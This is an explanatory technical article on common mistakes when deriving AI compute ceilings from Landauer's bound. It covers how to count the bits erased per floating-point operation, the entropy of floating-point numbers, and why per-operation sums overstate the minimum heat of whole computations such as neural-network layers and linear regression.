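# Common errors in deriving AI compute ceilings from Landauer's bound

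## What Landauer's bound says and how a compute ceiling is built from it

Landauer's bound is the minimum heat a physical device releases when it erases information. For one bit, the minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued for this bound in his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

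At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures. The exact temperature matters little. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) uses 293 K and gets 2.8 × 10^-21 joules. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, a range that includes the temperatures of ordinary chips, the figure rises only from 2.6 × 10^-21 to 3.6 × 10^-21 joules.

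People who write about artificial intelligence use the bound to estimate how much computation is possible. Large AI models consume a great deal of electricity, and their developers count the arithmetic in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a limited number of digits. If each operation has a minimum energy, then a given supply of energy allows only a limited number of operations. This maximum is a compute ceiling, and some authors use it to draw conclusions about the best possible chip, or even about how intelligent a machine could become. Deriving such claims from kT ln 2 takes several steps, and a mistake can change the result by less than a factor of two or by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending on the step.

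### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The simplest memory that shows this is a box with one gas particle in it and a wall down the middle. Sagawa (2013) works through this model in detail in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*. The memory holds a 0 if the particle is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle in the left half, whichever half it started in. To do this, one removes the wall, which takes no work, and then slowly pushes a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains. Pushing the piston takes work because the particle keeps striking it. The pressure of a one-particle gas in a volume V is kT/V, and adding up pressure times change in volume while the volume halves gives kT ln 2 of work. The particle's average energy is the same at the end as at the start, so all of that work leaves through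 the walls as heat.

The second law of thermodynamics sets the same minimum for any device that gets rid of entropy as heat. Before the erasure, the memory is equally likely to be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If they gain it as heat at temperature T, they must take in at least kT ln 2. Most physical devices do release the entropy as heat, but Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that a device could in principle export it in another form, for instance by writing random bits onto a tape outside the computer. This second argument does not depend on pistons, so it also applies to transistors and magnets.

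By the same reasoning, the bound on the heat is zero for any operation that does not reduce the number of possible states. Flipping a bit takes two possible starting states to two possible end states, and so does copying a bit into a cell known to hold a 0.

### The general form

Data in a real computer are seldom a single bit with even odds. The general form of the bound covers any operation on any data:

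minimum heat = kT ln 2 × (entropy of the inputs − entropy of the outputs)

Entropy here is the average information in a variable, in bits: for each possible value take its probability p, multiply by log2(1/p), and add up the results. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, derive the formula under stated conditions. The computer ends with the same average energy it began with, it stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, and each logical state corresponds to the same number of microscopic arrangements. Some small cases:

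| Operation | Entropy in (bits) | Entropy out (bits) | Bits lost | Minimum heat at 300 K (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a random bit to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.87 × 10^-21 |
| Reset a bit that is 0 nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.35 × 10^-21 |
| Reset a bit that is certainly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a random bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of two random bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.87 × 10^-21 |
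| AND of two random bits | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 3.41 × 10^-21 |

In the third row, the bit is already 0, and Condon and colleagues treat it as obvious that setting it to 0 requires no action. The minimum therefore depends on the statistics of the data and not on the size of the register that holds them, which many derivations do not account for. The bound cannot be calculated from a count of wires.

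The AND gate is a small example of this. It has two input bits and one output bit, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are random, the output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 three quarters of the time, so it contains only 0.81 bits of information. The gate therefore loses 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits, which *Differential information theory* (2021) rounds to 1.2. Counting wires would give a loss of one bit. That count is correct for XOR, whose output is 1 when the inputs differ, because its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

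*The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012) gives a different figure for the same AND gate, about 1.6 kT ln 2, which is the work needed to guarantee success in a single run. It comes from the three input pairs that all lead to the output 0 (log2 3 is about 1.6). The 1.19 figure is an average over many runs, so it is the one to use for a chip that performs enormous numbers of these operations.

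A bit can be erased for less than kT ln 2 if one of the conditions above is broken and the region that stands for 0 is larger than the region that stands for 1. Part of the entropy that the logical state loses can then go into the particle's extra freedom inside the 0 region, so less has to leave as heat. Sagawa includes a term for this in his version of the bound, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment on such an asymmetric memory in which the average work could fall below kT ln 2. This doesn't get around a compute ceiling, because a computer reuses its memory, and the energy it saves by resetting to the larger region is used up when new data push the memory into the smaller one.

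### Two meanings of "reversible"

An operation is logically reversible if one can work out its inputs from its outputs. Flipping a bit is logically reversible, but resetting one is not. The physical process that carries out an operation is thermodynamically reversible if it releases no more heat than the bound requires, so that the total entropy of the device and its surroundings stays the same.

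Erasing a bit with a slow piston is logically irreversible but thermodynamically reversible. It releases exactly kT ln 2 of heat, and if the piston moves back out just as slowly, the gas returns all the work. Once the wall is back in place, the particle is again equally likely to be in either half, but the original bit is lost because the particle may not be in the half where it started. Sagawa adds that the same erasure at any finite speed releases more than kT ln 2 and is then irreversible both logically and thermodynamically.

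The opposite combination, logical reversibility without thermodynamic reversibility, is common. An inverter, the circuit that flips a bit, is logically reversible, but in CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips, it turns its signal energy into heat each time it switches. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* states the general result that neither property implies the other.

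Readers who confuse logical with thermodynamic reversibility can make two mistakes. They may conclude from the statement that erasure "can be thermodynamically reversible" that the heat is avoidable, when kT ln 2 per random bit still passes into the surroundings. They may also wrongly suppose that reversible logic saves energy by itself on ordinary hardware, because logically reversible operations have no minimum heat output. Reversible computing needs both properties to get more operations out of a joule than the usual ceiling allows.

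### Experiments and a dispute over the derivation

Laboratories have approached the bound since 2012. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe a memory made of one microscopic particle in a double well. The mean heat per erasure levelled off at kT ln 2 as the cycle lengthened. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report coming within 1% of the bound with a tiny vibrating lever when the erasure lasts about a hundred times as long as the lever takes to settle. For slow erasures, the excess over the bound is inversely proportional to the duration. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports agreement with the bound within two standard deviations for magnetic islands, which are closer to what a manufacturer might build.

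Philosophers and some physicists still argue about the derivation. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) presents the bound as a direct and rigorous consequence of statistical physics. John Earman and John Norton had already attacked that kind of confidence in a two-part paper published in 1998 and 1999. More recently, *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) cites a 2025 article which holds that measurement, not erasure, defeats the demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules to turn heat into work with no other effect. A reader who sides with the critics has reason to trust a ceiling based on erasure less, but the critics offer no different number to use instead.

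### From the bound to a ceiling

The T in the formula is the temperature of whatever finally absorbs the heat. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern version, in which the heat entering each reservoir is divided by that reservoir's temperature, and the sum of these ratios must be at least as large as the drop in the computer's entropy. Cooling the chip does not help, because a refrigerator needs work to move the heat into a warmer room, and even an ideal one brings the total back up to kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature.

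The usual ceiling is then one division:

maximum number of operations = energy budget ÷ (kT ln 2 × bits erased per operation)

An energy budget of one joule gives a ceiling in operations per joule, or FLOP/J if the operations are floating-point. A power in watts gives a ceiling in operations per second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes this procedure and calls the result the "Landauer limit". At 300 K, the ceiling is 2.9 × 10^20 per joule for AND gates on random inputs and 3.5 × 10^18 per joule for a hypothetical operation that erases 100 bits. A one-kilowatt machine could perform at most 3.5 × 10^21 of these 100-bit operations per second.

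The arithmetic is easy, and all the difficulty is in what people assume when they fill it in. In the order in which the assumptions come up:

1. Somebody has correctly counted the bits that one operation erases. For a FLOP this depends on the number format and on what becomes of the inputs.
2. Erasure per operation, times the number of operations, equals the erasure of the whole computation, even though most results go straight into the next operation.
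3. The computer has to erase in the first place. Landauer himself came to deny any unavoidable energy cost per step: Landauer, in *Information Is Physical*, puts the denial directly under the title.
4. Erasure is the only thing that costs energy. Real machines work under constraints of speed and design that add to the bill, and for this reason Wolpert and colleagues call the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers".
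5. When someone sets the ceiling beside a real chip to see how much room for improvement is left, both figures refer to the same operation in the same number format.
6. If the power consumption of the human brain serves as a check, there is some agreed way to count what a brain does in operations.
7. A limit on operations is a limit on what an AI system can achieve.

### Writing kT for kT ln 2

The smallest error in these derivations is leaving out the ln 2, which happens before any of the seven errors. Ho and colleagues write that kT ln 2 at 300 K is 4 × 10^-21 joules, but that is the rounded value of kT (4.14 × 10^-21). The correct figure is 2.87 × 10^-21, smaller by a factor of 1.4. A ceiling based on the wrong figure allows 2.4 × 10^20 erasures per joule instead of the 3.5 × 10^20 that the bound allows. The error doesn't matter in their paper, because they then add one or two orders of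 magnitude for reliability.

Using kT instead of kT ln 2 is an easy mistake, partly because the loose usage is as old as the subject. The abstract of Landauer's 1961 paper gives the heat for each irreversible function as "of the order of kT", and Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalls that people in the 1950s routinely associated an energy of about kT with every logic step. Units also cause confusion, because physicists often take entropy with natural logarithms, which makes the multiplier kT, while computer scientists take it in bits, which makes the multiplier kT ln 2. Mixing the conventions puts the answer out by the same factor of 1.4, in either direction. Barros and colleagues calculate that kT is the correct figure in one special case, a very fast erasure of a lightly damped memory, where the heat has no time to escape during the step. A chip paper that gives about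 4 × 10^-21 joules as the room-temperature bound is almost certainly not describing that case, and its ceiling needs multiplying by 1.4.

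## Counting the bits erased by one floating-point operation

Some derivations skip the count and treat each bit erasure as one operation. One joule allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at 300 K, so they arrive at a ceiling of 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/J. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper on deriving conclusions from stored knowledge, makes a similar assumption about inference steps. It assumes that each step erases about one bit, and it sets its units so that a step dissipates at least kT ln 2. That assumption is legitimate for abstract steps, but it does not carry over to a floating-point operation, which takes in two numbers of many bits each and returns one.

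One bit per operation is roughly right for one-bit numbers, since multiplying them takes a single AND gate, which loses 1.19 bits. In the formats that AI chips use, a multiplication that discards both its inputs loses between 5 and 26 bits, so a ceiling that assumes one bit is too high by about an order of magnitude. Some authors make much larger errors in the other direction by assuming that a single operation erases thousands or even billions of bits.

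### Counts based on the size of the numbers

The usual correction is to subtract the output bits from the input bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, does this for 8-bit numbers. The operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds the total to 10 bits. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. For N-bit numbers, the same rule gives a loss of N bits.

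This count has the right form, but it uses storage size instead of entropy. The two are equal only if every bit pattern is equally likely in both the inputs and the result. The allowance of two bits for intermediate results is also hard to justify, because an ideal machine needs none and an ordinary circuit needs many more.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation at a precision of N bits loses about N bits in an ideal implementation built from reversible gates, or about N log N bits on an estimate he considers more realistic. He gives no derivation for either figure. For N = 10, the counts are 10 bits and 33 bits (using base-2 logarithms), which correspond to 2.9 × 10^-20 and 9.5 × 10^-20 joules at 300 K. Takahashi puts the energy loss at about 10^-18 joules, about ten times what his higher count implies.

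*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) uses a higher count. It multiplies the bound by 2 × 64 = 128 bits for each double-precision operation, which counts every bit of both inputs as erased and does not subtract the 64-bit result. This would be correct for a machine that erased the result along with the inputs, but if the result goes on to another operation, the count for that operation includes the same 64 bits again. Subtracting the result halves the number of bits erased to 64 and doubles the compute ceiling.

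*Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts bits per token instead of per operation, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Picking one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, but ordinary English carries only about 3 to 5 bits per token, and the paper uses 12 as a working figure. This gives a floor of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules per token. But those 12 bits describe the output, while Landauer's bound applies to information the computer erases in producing it. A model might perform 10^11 operations per token, which would make 12 bits per token about 10^-10 bits per operation. Comparing that number with a ceiling in FLOP/J requires first deciding which inputs and intermediate results the computer erased.

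### One multiplication, three answers

Multiplying two random 4-bit integers, a case small enough to check by hand, shows why the counts disagree. Each integer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so there are 256 equally likely pairs, and the inputs hold 8 bits of information. The product can be as large as 225, which also takes 8 bits to store. Measured by storage, the multiplication therefore loses nothing.

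The multiplication does lose information, because the 256 possible pairs give only 90 different products, and most of these come from more than one pair. A product of 12 could have come from six pairs (1 × 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and their reverses), so log2 6 = 2.58 bits are missing. A product of 0 could have come from 31 pairs.

| Pairs that share the product | Products of this kind | Pairs in total | Bits lost |
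|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 104 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 2.58 |
| 31 | 1 (the product 0) | 31 | 4.95 |

Weighting each row by its share of the 256 pairs gives an average loss of 1.91 bits. Nearly a third of that comes from multiplication by zero. This average applies when the machine keeps the full product and discards both factors. If it also keeps one factor, it can recover the other by division unless the kept factor is 0. That happens in one case out of sixteen and loses 4 bits, so the average loss falls to 0.25 bits.

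Chips often don't keep the full product, however. They return a result in the same format as the inputs, and a 4-bit result can hold at most 4 bits of information, so at least 4 of the original 8 bits are lost. Keeping the upper half of the product loses 4.8 bits, and keeping the lower half loses 4.3. Most of this loss comes from shortening the product.

The largest figure comes from looking inside the circuit. A standard multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. Sixteen AND gates multiply each binary digit of one number by each digit of the other, and twelve adders then sum the columns. Eight of these are full adders, which add three bits, and four are half adders, which add two. Every adder produces a sum bit and a carry bit. Suppose now that each gate discards its inputs as soon as it has produced its output, and that the inputs at every gate are random:

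- An AND gate loses 1.19 bits, so 16 of them lose 19.0.
- A full adder takes in 3 bits, and its output reveals only how many of them were 1. That output holds 1.81 bits, so the adder loses 1.19, and 8 adders lose 9.5.
- A half adder takes in 2 bits and its output holds 1.5, so it loses 0.5, and 4 adders lose 2.

The total is 30.5 bits, but this count is simplified. In the real circuit, the adders receive the outputs of the AND gates, which are 1 only a quarter of the time, and a half adder that adds two such outputs loses 0.375 bits instead of 0.5. However, the adders are themselves made of smaller gates, which may also discard their inputs. If they all do, and each full adder consists of two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate, and each half adder of one XOR and one AND, the total rises to about 72 bits.

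The circuit can lose 30 bits from an 8-bit input because it copies the input bits. Each one goes to four AND gates, and copying a bit into an empty cell has no minimum heat. But each gate erases its copies independently, so the circuit must release heat several times for the same information. A better-designed circuit could use one copy to clear another, which also has no minimum heat, and release heat for that information only once.

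All three figures are correct, because each counts something different. The function "multiply and keep the whole product" requires a loss of 1.9 bits on any machine. The function "multiply and return a 4-bit result", which is closer to what a chip does, requires a loss of 4 bits or more. The 30-bit figure applies only to one particular circuit run in one particular way, so it is not a physical limit on multiplication in general. D'Ambrosia and colleagues make the same distinction when they calculate the minimum for a computation "all-at-once", from inputs to output. They note that resetting the intermediate registers as well would take more energy.

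The gap between the number of bits the function has to lose and the number the circuit loses also widens as the inputs get longer. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, and by the same count it loses 137 bits. A function that keeps only 8 bits of the product has to lose only a little more than 8. The circuit's loss grows roughly with the square of the input width N, so for this design Takahashi's "more realistic" N log N, which gives 24 bits at N = 8, is much too low.

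### Counting transistors

Ho and colleagues, whose research organisation Epoch studies trends in AI, count something else for the same 4-bit multiplier. They allow 6 transistors for each AND gate, 28 for each full adder and 12 for each half adder:

16 × 6 + 8 × 28 + 4 × 12 = 368 transistors

Ho and colleagues reduce this count to 300 transistors, since designing the circuit as a whole can usually save a few. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch at any step, which leaves 30 switches per operation. Ho and colleagues treat this as the minimum for a 4-bit floating-point operation, using the integer multiplier as a proxy for a floating-point one.

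The stand-in is reasonable. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that gives a power of two, and a significand that gives the digits, and multiplying two of them mostly means multiplying their significands. One common 8-bit format has a precision of four binary digits, so the multiplier inside it is a 4-bit one. (The circuit also has to add the exponents and round the result.)

Besides the multiplier, a real chip contains control logic and extra circuits for speed and reliability. Ho and colleagues allow a factor of ten for these and assume at the upper end that low activity barely reduces the count, which gives 3,000 switches. Their full range for an efficient chip is therefore 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation.

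As a check, Ho and colleagues estimate the number of transistors per operation in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. If all of them worked only on 16-bit operations, each operation would take up about 148,000 transistors for one clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them do, which gives at least 49,000 per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800, if the number grows with the square of the number of bits, so the real chip uses roughly ten times as many.

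The 30 switches in this estimate are unrelated to the 30 bits that the gates lose. The number of switches is a tenth of a rounded transistor count, while the number of bits is a sum of entropies. The two happen to be close for a 4-bit multiplier, which makes them especially easy to confuse.

Counting switches can overestimate or underestimate the number of bits erased. An inverter's transistors switch whenever its input changes, yet it loses no information. Writing a new random bit over an old one loses one bit of information, but the cell has to switch only when the two values differ, which is half the time. Ho and colleagues don't treat switches as erased bits. They multiply their switch count by an energy per switch that is 10 to 350 times kT ln 2, so their result is an estimate for a particular technology.

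*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design for a chip on which robots would plan their actions, also counts erased bits separately from gate operations. When the chip overwrites a predicted state of the world with a new one, it loses any information about the old state that cannot be inferred from the new one. The paper multiplies this loss by kT ln 2 to get a lower bound on energy, which is zero if the update preserves all the information. It calculates a separate bound by multiplying the number of gate operations by the energy per switch. The paper gives no number for the thermodynamic bound because it depends on the statistics of the states.

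Other calculations do treat transistor switches as erasures, including one in *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a LessWrong discussion. Its example is a PlayStation 5, which performs about 10^13 FLOP per second on 200 watts. At the bound, the same power would allow 7 × 10^22 bit erasures per second, a number almost ten orders of magnitude larger. The calculation attributes six of those ten orders to the conversion from FLOP to bit erasures, based on an estimate of the transistor switches in each FLOP. If it counted only the bits that a multiplication has to lose, the conversion would account for one or two orders of magnitude, even for 32-bit numbers. The calculation therefore puts the physical ceiling at least four orders of magnitude too low.

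*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives an optimistic and a pessimistic count of the bits discarded by one 64-bit computation. The optimistic count is 64, because the computation overwrites one register. The pessimistic count is 4.3 billion, which assumes that every transistor in the processor discards a bit. The two counts differ by a factor of 67 million, and the paper places the true count somewhere in between.

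It is much nearer to the optimistic end, and simple arithmetic partly explains why. The machine in the example has four processors and performs 1.2 × 10^12 computations per second. At a clock rate of about 3 GHz, each processor completes around a hundred computations per cycle. Attributing the whole chip's bit erasures to each computation therefore counts each transistor about a hundred times, even if every transistor did discard a bit in every cycle.

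In its supplement, *Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) uses a less extreme conversion to compare supercomputers with a device that adds single bits. It cites an estimate that one FLOP can take as many as 1,000 single-bit operations, and warns that the number depends heavily on the processor's design. This is a fair way to compare the hardware, but it gives a count of erasures only if we also assume that each single-bit operation loses about one bit.

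### How much information a floating-point number holds

Random integers are a convenient example, but AI chips mostly work with floating-point numbers, whose values are far from equally likely. *The Entropy of Floating Point Numbers* (Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues, 2026) works out how much information these numbers hold.

Their starting point is a known rule for rounding to an evenly spaced grid. The entropy of the rounded value is approximately h − log2 Δ, where Δ is the spacing of the grid and h, the differential entropy, measures how widely the original values spread. A finer grid gives more possible results and therefore more bits. Floating-point numbers don't have an even grid, since the spacing doubles at every power of two. Daniels and colleagues therefore average log2 Δ over the distribution, and they replace the staircase of spacings by a straight line proportional to the size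 of the number. This gives

entropy ≈ p − 1/2 + h − (average of log2 |x|)

where p is the precision, the number of significant binary digits including the leading one. For values from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, the formula comes to p + 2.46 bits.

The answer does not depend on the variance. Doubling every value adds one bit to h and one to the average of log2 |x|, so the two changes cancel. Likewise, doubling a stored number raises its exponent by one and leaves its sign and digits unchanged.

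The sign holds one of these bits, and the p − 1 stored digits of the significand hold almost p − 1, because they are close to random. That leaves about 2.5 bits for the exponent, even in a format that gives it 8. Most of the exponent is predictable because Gaussian values cluster. With a standard deviation of 1, three values in four lie between 1/4 and 2 in size and so have one of only three exponents. D'Ambrosia and colleagues say this explains why other researchers have found little entropy in the exponents of neural-network weights and a lot in their digits.

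The formula requires a format with enough exponents to make very large and very small values rare. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the exact entropy matches the formula well with four or more exponent bits. The derivation also assumes an idealised format without a zero. The straight-line approximation is off by at most half a bit, apart from effects at the ends of the range, and by much less for most distributions.

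The shape of the distribution matters little as long as it is centred on zero. A uniform distribution gives p + 1.94 bits, and the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution gives p + 2.78. Moving the centre matters much more. Values with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 nearly all have the same sign and exponent, and even their first digits hardly vary, so each holds only about 3 bits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Many neural networks also replace every negative value with zero. If this makes half of the values zero and the rest are the positive half of a Gaussian, a bfloat16 number holds about 5.7 bits.

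### The loss in one floating-point multiplication

Putting these entropies into the general form of the bound gives an estimate for a typical FLOP. The figures below were calculated from the formula of Daniels and colleagues and do not appear in their paper.

Suppose an operation multiplies two independent Gaussian values with mean zero, rounds the product to the same format and discards both inputs. The inputs hold 2 × (p + 2.46) = 2p + 4.93 bits. The product is not Gaussian. Because both inputs vary in size, it is spread over more powers of two than either input, and the formula gives about p + 3.07 bits for it. The operation therefore erases p + 1.86 bits, or roughly p + 2.

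The sum of two independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian, so the two inputs and the output of an addition each carry p + 2.46 bits. An addition that discards both inputs therefore loses p + 2.46 bits. The half-bit difference between addition and multiplication does not matter when estimating a ceiling.

| Format | Bits stored | Precision p | Entropy of one value (bits) | Loss per multiplication (bits) |
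|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with 5 exponent bits | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 8-bit with 4 exponent bits | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 32-bit | 32 | 24 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| 64-bit | 64 | 53 | 55.5 | 54.9 |

At very low precision, the last column is only a rough guide, because the inputs take so few values that their products are spread unevenly over the values the format can represent.

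The rule of N bits erased for N-bit numbers agrees fairly well with these figures. It overstates the loss in every row, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for the two 8-bit formats and bfloat16 and by less for the longer formats. Forethought's figure of 10 bits is about twice the estimate for 8-bit numbers and happens to match the estimate for bfloat16. A ceiling derived from the rule will therefore be slightly too low, but of the right order of magnitude for a single multiplication that discards both inputs.

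Number formats make a larger difference than this. Going from 8-bit to 32-bit numbers raises the number of bits erased per operation by a factor of four or five and lowers the ceiling by the same factor. Comparing a ceiling for one format with a chip's performance in the other introduces an error of that size.

### Ceilings by counting rule

The table shows 3.48 × 10^20, the number of bit erasures per joule at 300 K, divided by each count. "Gaussian values" refers to multiplying two independent Gaussian values with mean zero and discarding both inputs.

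| What the author counts | Number format | Bits per operation | Ceiling (operations per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, by assumption | none | 1 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Function, full product kept | 4-bit integer | 1.9 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Function, upper half of product kept | 4-bit integer | 4.8 | 7.3 × 10^19 |
| Function, Gaussian values | 8-bit, p = 4 | 5.9 | 5.9 × 10^19 |
| Function, Gaussian values | bfloat16 | 9.9 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
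| Inputs minus output, rounded up | 8-bit | 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| Function, Gaussian values | 32-bit | 25.9 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Every gate, adders as single gates | 4-bit integer | 30.5 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| N log N | N = 10 | 33.2 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| One overwritten register | 64-bit | 64 | 5.4 × 10^18 |
| Every gate, adders taken apart | 4-bit integer | 72 | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| Both inputs, no credit for the result | 64-bit | 128 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
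| Single-bit operations, one bit each | not stated | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| An H100's share of transistors, one bit each | 16-bit | 148,000 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| A whole processor's transistors, one bit each | 64-bit | 4.3 × 10^9 | 8.1 × 10^10 |

The ceilings cover more than nine orders of magnitude, although every row uses the same temperature and the same kT ln 2. The last two rows count hardware and are not limits from Landauer's bound. Among the others, a tenfold gap can reflect a real difference between two number formats or a disagreement between two authors about what the machine discards. A ceiling in FLOP/J is meaningful only with a number format and a counting rule that specifies which inputs the machine discards, how it rounds the result, and whether bits are counted for the whole function or for each gate.

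## Counting erasure over a whole computation

Many authors multiply the number of bits that one FLOP erases by the number of FLOP in a program and present the result as the least energy that physics allows. That result applies to a machine that discards its inputs after every operation. Landauer's bound depends only on the entropy at the start and end of the computation, not on a sum over its operations.

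Suppose a computation adds and subtracts two random 4-bit integers, a and b, and keeps both results in full. An addition that discards its inputs loses 3.3 bits on average, because most sums can come from several pairs of inputs, and a subtraction loses the same amount. Counted separately, the two operations lose 6.6 bits. But the inputs can be recovered from the two results, since adding the sum to the difference gives 2a and subtracting the difference from the sum gives 2b. Together the operations therefore lose nothing, and their minimum heat is zero. Apart from a multiplication by a constant, this pair of operations is the basic step of the fast Fourier transform, one of the most widely used algorithms in computing.

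The error grows with how often a program reuses the same data. A number used in 10,000 operations counts 10,000 times in a per-operation sum, although its information can be erased only once.

### One layer of a neural network

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in layers that multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, uses bfloat16 for all its numbers, and has weights that don't change between uses. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer has 10^8 weights. It performs 10^8 multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2 × 10^8 FLOP.

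A machine that discards both inputs of every operation loses about 10 bits per FLOP, or 2 × 10^9 bits for the layer. But the layer takes in only 10,000 unknown numbers. If these are Gaussian with mean zero, each holds about 10.5 bits, for a total of 1.05 × 10^5 bits. The layer need not lose more information than it receives, so the necessary loss is at most about 5 × 10^-4 bits per FLOP. Whatever their distribution, 10,000 numbers of 16 bits hold at most 1.6 × 10^5 bits, which gives a limit of 8 × 10^-4 bits per FLOP.

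The weights are not included in this count because they are the same before and after the computation. A chip copies them from memory and later overwrites the copies, but the originals remain, so clearing the copies has no minimum heat.

| What the machine discards | Bits lost in the layer | Bits per FLOP | Minimum heat at 300 K (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layer's inputs | at most 1.05 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 3.0 × 10^-16 |
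| Both inputs of every FLOP | 2.0 × 10^9 | 10 | 5.9 × 10^-12 |
| The inputs of every gate in the multipliers | 1.4 × 10^10 | 68 | 3.9 × 10^-11 |

(The last row uses the 137 bits that the gates of a simple 8-bit multiplier lose, and leaves out the additions.) Only the first row follows from the function the layer computes. It gives a ceiling of at least 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP/J, about 20,000 times the second row's. An author who presents the second row as a law of nature makes the ceiling for this layer too low by that factor.

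The true minimum can be lower still. If the outputs determine the inputs, the layer need not lose any information. But if the network replaces negative outputs with zero and half of them are negative, the 10,000 outputs hold at most 5.7 × 10^4 bits, and the layer must lose at least 4.8 × 10^4 bits. For such a layer, the minimum is between 2 × 10^-4 and 5 × 10^-4 bits per FLOP.

These figures depend on the number of outputs and layers, so they can't be reused for other computations. In a layer with m outputs, each input takes part in 2m operations, so the limit is 5.2/m bits per FLOP. With a single output, it is 5.2 bits per FLOP, close to the per-operation count. If 100 layers of the example's size are connected in sequence, each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and only the first layer's inputs count. The network then performs 2 × 10^10 FLOP and has to erase at most 5 × 10^-6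 bits per FLOP.

All of this holds only if the machine undoes its intermediate results instead of discarding them. The layer produces 10^8 products and nearly as many partial sums. If the machine overwrites each of them with the next, as current AI chips do, it releases heat for every one, and the total returns to the order of 10^9 bits. To avoid this, it has to reverse the steps that produced them while the inputs are still available, which takes extra operations and memory.

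### Fitting a line to data

D'Ambrosia and colleagues make an input-output calculation for a complete learning algorithm that is small enough to solve on paper. The algorithm fits a straight line through the origin to n independent data points (x, y), so the slope is the only number it has to find. The x values are Gaussian with mean zero, and each y is the true slope times x plus Gaussian noise. Every number is in 32-bit floating point, which has 24 bits of precision.

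Their computer works in cycles. It begins with every register in a known state, loads the data, computes the slope, resets everything except the slope, and passes the slope on to another system. Loading data into empty registers has no minimum heat, and neither has handing over the result. What remains is the entropy of the data minus the entropy of the slope. For the exact solution, which divides the sum of all the products xy by the sum of all the x², this gives

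minimum heat = kT ln 2 × (n × entropy of one data point − entropy of the slope)

The two numbers in a data point are related, so knowing x makes y easier to predict. The entropy of the point is therefore lower than that of two separate numbers:

entropy of one data point ≈ 2 × (p + 2.46) − ½ log2(1 + S)

Here S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance in y due to the line divided by the variance due to noise. With p = 24 and S = 1, each point holds 52.4 bits. For 1,000 points and a true slope of 1, the fitted slope holds about 21 bits, so the computation must erase about 52,400 bits and release 1.5 × 10^-16 joules at room temperature.

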